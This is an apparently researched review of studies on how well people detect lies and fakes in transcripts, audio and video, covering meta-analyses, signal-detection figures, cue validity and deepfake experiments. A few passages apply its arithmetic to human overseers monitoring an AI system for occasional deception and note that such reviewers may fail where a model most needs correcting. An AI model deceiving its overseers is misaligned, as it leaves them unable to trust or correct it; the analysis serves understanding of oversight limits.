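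The evidence that the voice adds little to the words is weaker. Subtracting the comparisons in the table from the total leaves at most 28 between transcripts and audio or audiovisual recordings, so a modest benefit from hearing the speaker could have gone undetected.

Judges also believed speakers less in silent video than in audio (a difference of 0.34) or in video with sound (0.29). They believed transcripts less than video with sound, by 0.32, though only five comparisons tested this. On this limited evidence, adding a voice and a face to the words makes judges more trusting but not noticeably better at telling truths from lies.

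Bond and DePaulo attribute the poor results for silent video to the stereotype that liars look tormented by guilt and fear. With only a picture to go on, people look for signs of torment, but an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can look just as tormented. Ekman and Friesen's older theory predicted that the body would reveal a lie more than the face, because people control their faces better. Judges who saw only the face did no better than chance, as the theory predicts, but neither did judges who saw only the body.

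### What a "lie" verdict is worth when lies are rare

In 343 of the 384 samples, exactly half of the statements were lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the difference between judges' accuracy on truths and on lies the veracity effect. He warns that because of this effect, a result obtained with one proportion of lies does not apply to another.

Suppose that 5% of statements are lies, and that the judges perform at the average rates. Out of 1,000 statements, 50 are lies, and the judges call 24 of them lies. They also call 367 of the 950 truths lies. Only 24 of their 391 accusations are correct, or about 6%. In general, if b is the proportion of lies, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that a "lie" verdict is right is:

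bH / [bH + (1 − b)F]

If half the statements were lies, the same judges' accusations would be right 55% of the time. When only 5% of statements are lies, their "true" verdicts are right 95.7% of the time, which is only slightly above the 95% they would get by calling every statement true.

Making judges more cautious helps little. With a d′ of 0.23, judges who accuse only 1% of truthful speakers will catch about 1.8% of liars, and about 9% of their accusations will be right. For half of their accusations to be right while they still catch 47.6% of lies, they could accuse no more than 2.5% of truthful speakers. That would require a d′ of about 1.9, roughly eight times the average.

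The same arithmetic applies to a person who monitors an AI system for occasional deception, whatever their hit and false-alarm rates turn out to be. People's sensitivity to lies is far too low for this job in every channel that researchers have tested.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) used four meta-analyses to test whether people fail to recognise lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. Training could teach people to make better use of a rich channel if they are looking for the wrong signs, but it can't do much if good signs are scarce.

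They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people make judgements from uncertain cues, as a doctor does when estimating from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. A cue's validity is its correlation with the truth, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judge's verdict. A judge does well when the cues' utilisations match their validities and the validities are high.

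The first meta-analysis measured utilisation for 66 cues. Speakers seemed deceptive when they came across as incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), or when their stories were implausible (0.47). In surveys about signs of lying, avoiding the other person's eyes was the most common answer in 51 of 58 countries. Yet the correlation between eye contact and verdicts was only −0.15, so the cues people say they look for are a poor guide to the ones that influence them.

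Hartwig and Bond then compared utilisation with validity for the 57 cues that had enough data on both. Cues that influenced verdicts more also tended to be more valid, with a correlation of 0.59. But the average cue had a correlation of about 0.25 with verdicts and only 0.09 with actual lying. After allowing for this overall difference, they found that judges used only one cue, arm movements, significantly differently from what its validity would suggest.

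The figures for validity and utilisation came from different sets of studies, so the third meta-analysis used only studies that had measured both on the same speakers. Across the 25 such groups of speakers, validity and utilisation were more closely correlated, at 0.72.

The fourth meta-analysis considered cues in combination. One can use a set of cues to predict whether each speaker is lying, and use the same cues to predict the judges' verdicts. The judges' accuracy, expressed as the correlation between verdicts and actual lying, is then approximately:

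accuracy = R_lie × R_verdict × G

R_lie is how well the cues predict lying, R_verdict is how well they predict the verdicts, and G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. A G of 1 would mean that judges weight the cues relative to one another just as they should. The estimates were:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Judges seem to rely on roughly the right cues, but those cues are only weakly related to lying. If judges used them perfectly and consistently, R_verdict and G would both be 1, and accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.36. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If lies were that predictable, judges who used cues as they do now would reach about 0.47.

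Hartwig and Bond calculated G from the other three numbers in the equation rather than measuring it directly. This assumes that judges pick up no valid information beyond the cues that researchers have coded. If they pick up more, G is lower, and Hartwig and Bond estimate from other fields that it could be between 0.73 and 0.86. That would leave more room for improving people's choice of cues, but the scarcity of good cues would still be the larger problem.

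Attempts to train judges fit this account. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, reviews three meta-analyses of such training. By his figures, trained judges recognised 55% of lies and 56% of truths, compared with 49% and 58% for untrained judges. Levine concludes that training mostly makes people more cynical. The formulas partly support him. Response bias (c) almost disappears, falling from 0.11 to 0.01, but sensitivity (d′) also improves, from a very low level of about 0.18 to 0.28.

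In a 2005 experiment by Levine and colleagues, training judges to use irrelevant cues worked almost as well as training them to use valid ones. Judges who learned cues that were valid for the particular recordings scored 58%, those who learned irrelevant cues scored 56%, and those with no training scored 50%.

### The cues that each channel carries

The standard source on cue validity is a 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which covered 158 cues from 120 studies. Most of the cues had little or no connection with lying. Levine lists the cues that researchers had studied at least ten times. The following table gives a selection of these and shows the part of a recording in which a judge would find each one. A positive number means the cue was stronger in lies, and a negative number means it was stronger in truths.

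| Cue | Number of studies | Difference, in standard deviations | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 | Words |
| Uncertainty | 10 | +0.30 | Words and voice |
| Vocal tension | 10 | +0.26 | Voice |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 | Voice |
| Delay before answering | 32 | +0.02 | Timing of speech |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 | Picture |
| Pleasant facial expression | 13 | −0.12 | Picture |
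| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 | Picture |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | Picture |

These differences are on roughly the same scale as d′. A judge who only counted details would therefore have a sensitivity of about 0.30, slightly better than the average judge's 0.23 with all the cues available. The visual cues are the weakest, which fits the poor results for silent video. The vocal cues are not much weaker than the number of details, so in the two-cue model they should help even a judge who weights voice and content equally.

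Even these small differences may be overestimates. The first meta-analysis of cues, in 1981, put the difference in vocal pitch at 2.26 standard deviations. The estimate fell to 0.21 in 2003 and 0.18 a few years later. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that many published estimates are inflated because journals favour positive results and many estimates rest on a few small studies.

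A cue can also be misleading. In the first of the 2005 training experiments, Levine and colleagues taught one group four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. This group did worse than the groups that had learned irrelevant cues or no cues. The experimenters examined the recordings and found that three of the four cues were more common in the truths.

The recordings came from only two speakers, who differed from each other by 0.41 to 2.72 standard deviations, while their lies differed from their truths by only 0.20 to 0.35. This may be why having seen a speaker before helps judges. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges with some earlier exposure to the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those without it.

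All of these cues come from people who were lying deliberately, usually on the experimenter's instructions, and AI systems may not show them. Someone who invents a story may run short of details, but a language model can generate details for a false answer as easily as for a true one. The d′ of 0.23 also doesn't measure how well people recognise wrong answers, because these studies would have counted a sincerely mistaken speaker as telling the truth.

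### Truth-default theory

Levine (2014) explains why people miss lies with truth-default theory, a general account of deception. According to the theory, people presume that what others tell them is basically honest before they look for any cues. Levine considers this presumption useful because people could hardly communicate efficiently if they questioned everything. The presumption is wrong when somebody lies, but he thinks its benefits outweigh those errors.

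*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) contrasts two theories of how people judge honesty. In the first, people presume honesty and begin to doubt only when something triggers suspicion. In the second, the adaptive lie detector account, people weigh all the information they have by how diagnostic they think it is, and they reach "true" and "lie" verdicts by the same process. A video might mislead for a different reason under each theory. A judge who weighs information may give the speaker's manner too much weight because it seems diagnostic, while a judge who presumes honesty may never start looking for a lie.

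*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the veracity effect and the usual practice of showing judges equal numbers of truths and lies, all of which the overall accuracy figure of 54% obscures.

Levine argues that if demeanour reveals so little, people should pay attention to what a speaker says, the circumstances, and ways of persuading the speaker to be honest. For example, a tenant who thinks a landlord is bluffing about the notice period can look up the law and consider whether the landlord would gain from a shorter period, instead of studying the landlord's face.

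Bond and DePaulo describe a study in which people recalled how they had found out about a lie. They rarely mentioned how the liar had behaved at the time. Most discoveries took days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. Because the study covered only lies that were discovered, it cannot show how often the same methods fail. But it does suggest that the standard experiment, in which people judge strangers immediately, removes most of the information they normally use to detect lies.

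### High stakes and better questions

Researchers who defend behavioural cues object that most laboratory lies don't matter to the liar. Paul Ekman, the best known of them, argues that liars give themselves away through emotions such as fear and guilt, which they feel strongly only when the stakes are high. A student who lies about a film for course credit has little to fear. On this view, averaging hundreds of such studies shows only that trivial lies are hard to detect.

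Experiments give this argument some support. In 20 studies that varied how motivated speakers were to be believed, judges were somewhat better at telling lies from truths when speakers were motivated, by 0.17 on the scale used to compare media. But across the wider literature, Bond and DePaulo found no such advantage. They did find that motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. In silent video, judges believed 46.8% of motivated speakers and 54.4% of unmotivated ones. Motivation made no significant difference to how honest people sounded.

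In a more recent experiment, *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded 200 videos in which they told the truth or lied about a news event. The students had an incentive to be convincing and the judges had an incentive to be right, but the judges did little better than chance.

A reward for convincing a stranger is very different from the threat of prison. Bond and DePaulo reply that accuracy stays within a few points of 50% even in studies of lies by murderers, between lovers and in criminal interrogations. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people when both groups judged the same statements. Serious lies are a small part of the evidence, however, so the averages mainly reflect everyday lies.

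Levine objects that the argument from stakes can become circular. If a study finds no cues to lying, critics can say the stakes were too low, but their only evidence may be that the study found no cues. He also cites a second meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, from 2014, in which the stakes made no difference to how well cues predicted lying.

In the same meta-analysis, however, a combination of cues could classify 67.9% of statements correctly in the average study. Levine attributes much of this accuracy to overfitting. Researchers choose the weights that best separate lies from truths in their own recordings, then report how well those weights work on the same recordings. Different cues usually work in the next study, so a judge who meets a new speaker does not know in advance which ones to use.

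Aldert Vrij and colleagues propose drawing out cues to lying by making interviews more mentally demanding. Their theory is that liars, who are already working hard, will struggle more than honest people. This fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that lie detection is easier to improve by increasing the differences between liars and truth tellers than by teaching judges about cues.

Levine, who is also sceptical of demanding interviews, prefers questions whose answers can be checked. He points to a field experiment by Ormerod and Dando (2014) at international airports, in which security agents tried to identify mock passengers. Agents with two weeks of training in spotting suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, while agents who had instead learned to question passengers about their stories caught about two thirds.

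Levine gives only the hit rates, and a greater readiness to accuse people could explain part of the gap. The agents who asked questions also got the passengers to make further statements, which they could compare with the original story, so they did more than observe the same behaviour through a better channel.

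## Experiments that show the same true or false statement as text, sound or video

An experimenter can compare media without changing the speakers by filming each statement once, taking a sound recording and a transcript from the film, and randomly assigning each judge to one version. Because the speakers and their words are the same in every version, a group that scores higher does so either because of the medium or because it happened to get better judges. Statistical tests can estimate how likely chance is to produce such a difference.

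These experiments have limits even when participants are randomly assigned. The results might differ with speakers other than those recorded. A transcript of a filmed interview also differs from a written message, because a writer isn't on camera and has time to revise. Video shows the speaker's age, dress and looks as well as their behaviour, so an effect of video may not come from body language. An experiment that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one.

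### Three versions of 28 statements

In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) predicted that judges would do worst with video, and registered this prediction before collecting any data. They reasoned that visual signs of lying are weak, and that judges who can't see them might pay more attention to the words.

Fourteen people each told one true and one invented story about an unpleasant event in their lives, such as an accident or a crime. The research assistants knew the speakers and could therefore check which story was true. The 28 statements averaged about a minute and a half. Each of the 246 judges received four true and four false statements, each from a different speaker and all eight in the same medium.

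| Medium | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | All statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 60.7% | 39.3% | 50.0% |
| Transcript | 58.8% | 39.5% | 49.1% |
| Video with sound | 58.2% | 36.6% | 47.4% |

The last column is the average of the other two, because everyone judged as many truths as lies. Video came last, as predicted, but differences this small easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). Judges also rated each statement's credibility from 1 to 10, and the average ratings for truths and lies in all three media were between 5.9 and 6.1.

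Truth bias didn't vary either. Judges believed 60% or 61% of the statements in every medium, whereas in Bond and DePaulo's data they trusted transcripts less.

Bogaard and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed a difference of three or four percentage points between two media. They chose their sample size to test whether the medium affects truths and lies differently, rather than to measure the effect of the medium itself. Each judge gave only eight verdicts, so guessing alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. By a rough calculation, with some 82 judges per medium, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about eight points between two media. In the earlier literature, the average judge beat guessing by only half that much.

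A second difficulty is that judges seem unable to tell these lies from these truths in any medium. The figures give a sensitivity (d′) of exactly zero for sound alone, −0.04 for the transcript and −0.13 for the video. If they can't tell them apart, there is no ability for a distracting picture to reduce. The experiment was therefore a weak test of the prediction that video does harm.

This experiment was a better test of whether video helps, because scores were near 50% and had plenty of room to rise. The results are compatible with video changing scores by anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about three, compared with sound alone. They don't support the idea that seeing a speaker makes lies much easier to spot.

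The procedure may have made the three groups' results more similar. Before seeing any statements, all the judges read definitions of 17 verbal cues, such as coherence and amount of detail, and said whether each was more or less common in lies. Bogaard and colleagues acknowledge that this may have primed them to look for particular cues. People who simply watch a video might pay less attention to the words than these judges did.

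Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, studied lies about a theft. Students at the University of Amsterdam had either looked for a place to study or stolen a copy of an exam. In a filmed interview afterwards, all of them claimed to have been looking for a place to study. The experimenters showed 12 of these interviews to 109 people, as video or as transcripts.

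Readers were right 58.2% of the time and viewers 55.1%. The data were about three times as likely if the medium made no difference as if it made one, which is modest evidence for no difference. About half of the judges were instructed to go by the amount of detail, so the comparison does not concern unguided judgement alone.

### Experiments in which the medium mattered

*The MegaLab truth test* (Wiseman, 1995) reported a mass experiment with a far larger gap between channels. Sir Robin Day, a well-known British television interviewer, gave two interviews about his favourite film. He named *Gone With the Wind* in one, which was a lie, and *Some Like It Hot* in the other. BBC Radio 1 broadcast the sound, the *Daily Telegraph* printed the text, and the science programme *Tomorrow's World* showed the interviews on television. People then telephoned to say in which interview he had lied.

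Watts's press report, *'Politicians lie better on television'*, gives the share of correct judgements as 73% for radio, 64% for the newspaper and 52% for television, and says that 87,000 viewers called in. That many responses make the percentages very precise, but only for one man and one pair of answers.

The statements were the same in each medium, but nobody assigned people to a medium at random. Radio 1 listeners, *Telegraph* readers and *Tomorrow's World* viewers may have differed in age, interests and how well they knew Sir Robin. An organiser conceded to *The Independent* beforehand that the audience would be self-selected. With only one pair of interviews, it's also impossible to tell whether people detected the lie or chose it for another reason. Someone could have been right without noticing anything in Sir Robin's manner, either by guessing that he would prefer a comedy or by always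 suspecting the first of two interviews.

People have also judged more accurately with sound in some laboratory experiments. Bogaard and colleagues cite Culhane and colleagues (2014), who found higher accuracy with sound alone than with video, particularly when speakers talked about real rather than mock transgressions. They also cite Bradford and colleagues (2013), whose judges did worst with video when assessing true and false confessions.

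The University of Portsmouth's *Listen closely* describes a more striking gap in an experiment with mock suspects. Participants had to remember what the suspect said, think up follow-up questions and decide whether the suspect was honest. Those who only heard the suspect judged honesty correctly 61.7% of the time, compared with 35% for those who also saw the suspect. The audio-only group also asked more and better questions.

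The researchers' explanation is that watching adds mental effort to an already demanding task. This could explain why viewers asked worse questions, but it explains their accuracy less well. A judge who is too busy to take anything in should still get about 50% by guessing. A score as low as 35% suggests that something in the picture misled viewers, or that the particular suspects were unusual.

*Deception and Communication Media* (Brundell, 2011) offers a different explanation for the advantage of sound. In its laboratory studies, people caught lies more often when they communicated by sound alone than by sound and picture. Brundell then took a small set of messages from two of the speakers, adding a picture to some and removing it from others. Accuracy depended mostly on the medium in which the speaker had recorded the message, and less on the medium in which the judge received it.

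If that holds more widely, people who know they can't be seen tell lies that are easier to detect. Speakers in Brundell's studies also lied more often over an audio link. An experimenter who films everyone and then removes the picture would miss this effect, because all the speakers were on camera. But two speakers are too few to establish the effect. Brundell also found that judges were usually less accurate with transcripts than with richer media, and that they did badly when they could see a speaker but neither hear nor read the words.

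### Witnesses who wore veils

*Less is more?* (Leach, Ammar and colleagues, 2016) tested how covering part of a speaker's face affects lie detection when the voice and the rest of the body are still available. The researchers ran the study because courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had ruled against witnesses testifying in a niqab, which covers the face below the eyes. The courts believed, among other things, that one must see a face to detect a lie.

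Leach and colleagues randomly assigned women to lie or tell the truth, and to wear a niqab, a hijab (which covers the hair but not the face) or no veil. In the first study, 232 people in Canada judged the women's statements, and in the second, 291 people in Canada, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands did. Both groups judged the veiled women more accurately than the unveiled ones. The percentages below come from a blog post by Parasearcher (2016), so they deserve some caution. However, the gains for the niqab match the three to six points that Lob and colleagues attribute to the study.

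| | No veil | Hijab | Niqab |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 52% | 58% | 55% |
| Second study | 51% | 59% | 57% |

According to Pacific Standard, judges did no better than guessing when the witnesses wore no veil. Leach and colleagues suspected that the veils drew attention to the witnesses' eyes. But in the wider literature, eye contact has almost no connection with lying, so watching the eyes would help judges only if these liars' eyes happened to show that they were lying.

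Hiding the face doesn't easily explain these results, because the hijab leaves the whole face visible and judges were at least as accurate with it as with the niqab. Lob and colleagues also note this. A related abstract, *detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, describes an experiment in which 90 judges watched 60 women assigned to the same three conditions. Judges relied more on the words when a witness wore a niqab, but the veils had no significant effect on accuracy. With 90 judges, the experimenters might easily have missed a gain of a few points.

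The veil experiments are also not a true comparison of media, because each woman wore her veil while she spoke. Different women therefore appear in each condition, and the garment may have changed how they talked. The experiments are good evidence against the courts' assumption that a niqab makes lies much harder to detect, but weaker evidence that seeing less of a speaker helps people detect lies.

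### Stakes, kinds of lie and choice of speakers

Stakes do not clearly explain the conflicting results. If the picture distracts judges most when a lie is serious, experiments with serious lies should favour sound or text. Culhane and colleagues' results with real transgressions fit this idea. But Evanoff, Porter and Black (2014), also cited by Bogaard and colleagues, compared video with transcripts using emotional, high-stakes lies and found no significant difference in overall accuracy. Sir Robin Day's lie about a film had no serious consequences for him, yet it produced the widest gap among the three media.

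The kind of lie explains the results a little better. An earlier study by Bogaard and Meijer compared video with transcripts of unpleasant personal memories and also found no significant difference. The experiments that favoured sound used confessions, transgressions and mock suspects. Perhaps speakers who are defending themselves look more nervous, whether or not they are lying, and so give judges more misleading behaviour to watch. But the Amsterdam students were also denying a theft, and the medium made little difference for them.

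The length of the statements is another possible explanation. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that a minute and a half may be too short for the picture to become a distraction. None of these experiments varied the length while keeping the speakers the same, so this remains a guess.

The choice of speakers may explain more. In an experiment with only a few speakers, one or two unusual liars can determine which medium does best.

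Lob and colleagues ran two further experiments that illustrate this. They picked two sets of eight interviews from the same filmed pool. In the neutral set, liars and truth tellers looked away from the interviewer about equally often. In the misleading set, truth tellers looked away 80% of the time and liars 29%, the reverse of the popular stereotype that liars look away more.

In the first of these experiments, students who could judge as they liked were right about 57% of the time on both the neutral and the misleading set. In the second, new students judging the same clips with the same freedom were right about 58% of the time on the neutral set and 39% on the misleading one. This drop is much larger than the differences between media in Bogaard and colleagues' data. Lob and colleagues do not explain why the misleading set did not lower accuracy in the first experiment.

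Comparing video with transcripts on the misleading set alone might have suggested that seeing the speaker makes lie detection much worse, while using eight liars who happened to look shifty might have suggested that it is essential. Because the choice of speakers could change the conclusion this much, there is good reason to give little weight to Wiseman's one speaker and Brundell's two. The comparisons with 12 and 14 speakers found no clear effect of the medium, though they are also small samples of liars.

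### Telling judges which cue to use

In most of these experiments, judges could use any cue they liked. Those who read a transcript still had to decide what to look for, and removing the picture does not correct mistaken beliefs about how liars speak. Liars tend to give fewer details, but in Bogaard and colleagues' questionnaire, only 35% of the judges thought so, while 37% thought liars give more.

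Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the instruction. In the nine studies of *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, people assessed handwritten statements, transcripts, filmed interviews or live interviews. Those who relied on intuition performed at chance, while those who judged only by how detailed a statement was could consistently tell truths from lies.

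In one of the studies, 230 people read handwritten alibis from students who had either been walking around the campus or staged the theft of an exam. One group rated how truthful each statement was, and another rated how detailed it was without hearing anything about lies. The truthfulness ratings hardly separated truths from lies, with a standardised difference of 0.10, while the detail ratings separated them by 1.15. In another study, with transcripts of spoken interviews, the corresponding figures were 0.01 and 0.75. (These figures compare average ratings and are not values of d′.)

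Lob and colleagues measured the effects of both the rule and the medium, video or text. Judges who followed the rule rated each statement's detail from 0 to 10 and called it true if they gave it at least 6. They were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for unguided judges. The rule therefore raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, while reading instead of watching raised it by about three. Verschuere is also one of Lob's co-authors, so this is not an independent replication.

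The benefit came from the cue, not merely from having a rule to follow. In the last experiment, a third group of students had to judge by whether the speaker looked away. They were right 52.2% of the time on the neutral set, about chance, and 19% of the time on the misleading set.

Even judges with the detail rule did worse on the misleading set, where their accuracy fell from 83.5% to 59.5% in one experiment and from 79.3% to 68% in the other. Lob and colleagues conclude that people can't completely ignore a speaker's gaze. But truths and lies were also closer in detail in the misleading set. The original interviewers had rated its truths at 6.5 for detail and its lies at 4.5, compared with 7.0 and 3.0 in the neutral set. The rule would therefore probably have worked less well on the misleading set even in a transcript. Showing both sets as transcripts would have separated the effect of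 gaze from the effect of detail.

In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) re-analysed the two studies from the original work that tested whether one cue is better than several. In the eighth study, judges who used only detail were right 58.9% of the time, and judges who used detail along with three other cues were right 54.3% of the time. The re-analysis could not confirm that difference, but it did confirm the result of the ninth study. Zickfeld and Elbæk's doubts are about whether judges should ignore every other cue. The finding that detail works better than intuition does not depend on the eighth study.

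A more practical limit is that the rule suits alibis, where someone who really spent half an hour looking for a desk has much more to describe than a thief with a cover story. In the neutral set, the truthful statements were more than two and a half times as long as the false ones, so a judge could have done well just by timing them. DePaulo and colleagues found a much smaller difference in detail across the wider literature, and Lob and colleagues caution that their own results may be peculiar to this kind of experiment.

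The cut-off of 6 is also specific to the material. Judges who used it on brief statements would call almost all of them lies, and on long statements they would believe nearly everyone. To set a suitable cut-off, a judge needs to know how much detail honest people usually give when they answer the same question.

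## Experiments where sound and picture improve judgement

Most of the randomised experiments on lies found that the medium made little difference. The medium matters much more when the fact being judged directly affects the voice or the picture, for example when people judge how well two speakers know each other or whether a recording is genuine.

### Friends and strangers

Two old friends may discuss a question in much the same words as two people who have just met. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell such pairs apart, using recordings of 96 pairs, half of whom already knew each other. Each pair discussed a playful choice, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Every pair had the same type of question, so the topic could not reveal which pairs knew each other.

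The researchers cut a clip of about 20 seconds from each recording. They presented the clips to three groups of just over 90 people in the United States. One group read transcripts, one listened to the sound, and one watched the video with sound. Each person judged 32 clips.

| | Transcript | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, accuracy | 50.0% | 56.6% | 60.9% |
| Average person, sensitivity (d′) | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
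| Majority verdict, accuracy | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best AI model, accuracy | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Hearing the pair raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, and seeing them as well raised it by about 4.5 more. Neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Response bias was small in all three groups, so sound and video made people better at telling the pairs apart. With video, their d′ was more than twice the 0.23 calculated from Bond and DePaulo's data on lie detection.

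Girard and colleagues did not establish which cues people used. They cite earlier studies in which friends laughed along with each other more than strangers did, and in which outsiders could hear a connection between speakers who replied to each other quickly. An ordinary transcript omits the timing of laughter and replies. But the researchers deliberately chose a task in which the words would reveal little, so the experiment can't show how much a transcript loses in other conversations.

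### What majority votes reveal

Girard and colleagues defined the majority verdict as the answer that most of a clip's 25 to 35 judges gave. Voting helps because errors peculiar to one person, such as those caused by a lapse of attention, tend to cancel out. If many people notice a weak cue that usually points to the right answer, that cue can decide the vote even though each person's own verdict is unreliable.

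Majority voting raised accuracy by about 7 points with sound and 11 with video, but by only about 1 point with transcripts. This is good evidence that the voices and pictures contained a real signal that individual judges detected only weakly. If the transcripts had contained a similar signal, voting should have helped more with them.

Voting also shows how much of the error people share. If 31 people judged each clip independently, each with the same chance of being right on every clip, individual accuracies of 56.6% and 60.9% would produce majorities that are right about 77% and 89% of the time. The actual majorities did much worse because some clips misled most of the people who judged them, and a larger panel would not have corrected those errors.

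Some transcripts were much easier to judge than others. About two thirds or more of the readers would be right on a moderately easy one, and about a third or fewer on a moderately hard one. The readers were therefore not simply answering at random. They evidently agreed on some cues, but these led them to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. Agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence that a channel is informative, unless someone can check the verdicts against the facts.

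With only 96 clips, each majority figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The differences between individual judges' averages are more reliable because they are based on thousands of verdicts.

### AI models on the same clips

Girard and colleagues gave the task to 26 AI models from seven companies, using transcripts for nine, audio for twelve and video for five. Only three models, all made by Google, did significantly better than chance. The best models were about as accurate as the human majority in each medium, although picking the best of several models overstates how accurate they are.

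The best models did better with sound, but the picture did not help them. Google's Gemini Pro fell from 66.7% with sound to 57.3% with video. The leading models judged pairs to be strangers far too often. The best audio model recognised 93.8% of the strangers but only 39.6% of the friends and acquaintances. Its d′ was 1.21, against 0.68 for the human majority, so with a neutral threshold it might have been right about 73% of the time. Another audio model scored 50% because it called every pair familiar.

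These results cast some doubt on whether a person could check such a model by watching the video. The average person's d′ with video was 0.56, half that of the best model, and matching the model took a panel of people. The same clips also tended to be hard for both people and models, so a human reviewer would often be least reliable where the model most needed correcting.

### Real and fabricated speeches

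In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell if a politician had really given a speech. They used 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. For each fake, they wrote a script, had an actor imitate the politician's voice, and used software to match the lip movements in a real video to the new words. They later improved the videos and replaced the actors with computer-generated voices trained on the two presidents.

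| Share of correct verdicts | Actors' voices, 501 recruited participants | Actors' voices, 41,313 website visitors | Computer-generated voices, 1,006 recruited participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% (69% with subtitles) | 65% | 62% |
| Sound | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

In all three columns, people did worst with transcripts and best with video and sound together. Among the recruited participants, the advantage of sound over transcripts shrank from 24 points with actors to 7 with computer-generated voices. In a separate test in which everyone watched video with sound, people caught 83% of the fakes voiced by actors and 72% of those with computer-generated voices.

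The transcripts were hard to judge partly by design, because the collection balanced speeches that matched the public's idea of the politician's views with speeches that didn't. Readers therefore couldn't rely on whether the words sounded like him. Groh and colleagues conclude that people relied more on how something was said than on what was said. They cite an earlier study of a fabricated video of a Dutch politician, in which some viewers pointed to unnatural mouth movements and others to remarks that seemed out of place.

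In another experiment, 206 people heard either a president's real voice or an actor speaking the same words, and had to say which it was. Some also saw the real video of the speech, whichever voice they heard. With sound alone, people identified about 85% of the actors' clips and mistook 24% of the genuine ones for an actor's. With the video, they identified 75% and mistook 16%. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7 in both cases, but the response criterion (c) moved from −0.17 to 0.17. The genuine video made both real and imitated voices more believable, as the two-cue model predicts when the presentation is the same for true and false answers.

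People who are told to look for fakes may do better than people who are not. Groh and colleagues therefore asked another 200 participants only what came to mind after each speech, and counted how often they voiced suspicion. With video and sound, participants questioned 32.4% of the fakes and 6% of the real speeches. With sound alone, the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%, and with transcripts 7.3% and 4.8%. Even without a prompt, participants were clearly better at spotting fakes with video and sound, but they still did not question about two thirds of the fake videos.

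Participants were also less ready to call a speech fake when 80% of the speeches were fabricated than when 20% were, even though nobody told them the share. They may have expected a more even mix. If overseers behave the same way, they will raise more false alarms when failures are rare than when the set is balanced.

### Newer synthetic voices and faces

The fakes in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and synthetic media have improved since. The 2026 review *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* still cites Groh and colleagues as evidence that fakes are harder to detect in text. More recent experiments mostly test one medium at a time, so they show whether people can still detect fakes but provide less evidence about which channel is best.

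In recent studies, people's ability to recognise AI voices ranged from moderate to worse than chance. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners correctly identified AI voices about 60% of the time and judged a clone and the original speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to 16 clips from simulated scam calls and were right less often than chance. They took hesitations, pauses and expressive speech as signs of a human speaker, but current speech programs can imitate all three.

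Cloned voices are easier to detect when listeners can compare them with a real recording. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), listeners heard clones and real speech side by side and mistook the most convincing clones for the real speech in 35.6% of rounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clones reproduced the voice but lacked the surrounding sounds and the natural changes in pace and emotion. People can find AI-generated faces more human than real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it.

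In the largest of these studies, Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether speech clips were real or fake and learned the right answer after each one. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar game from 2021, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. They identified 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services.

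Müller and Choong interpret this as growing scepticism rather than a loss of ability to hear the flaws. But on these figures, people doubted more real recordings without catching more fakes, so their sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. Some of the drop may come from the material, because the real recordings in the newer game came partly from a collection published in 2022. The game also deliberately played more of the fakes that players found hard, so its averages do not describe how well people detect a typical synthetic voice.

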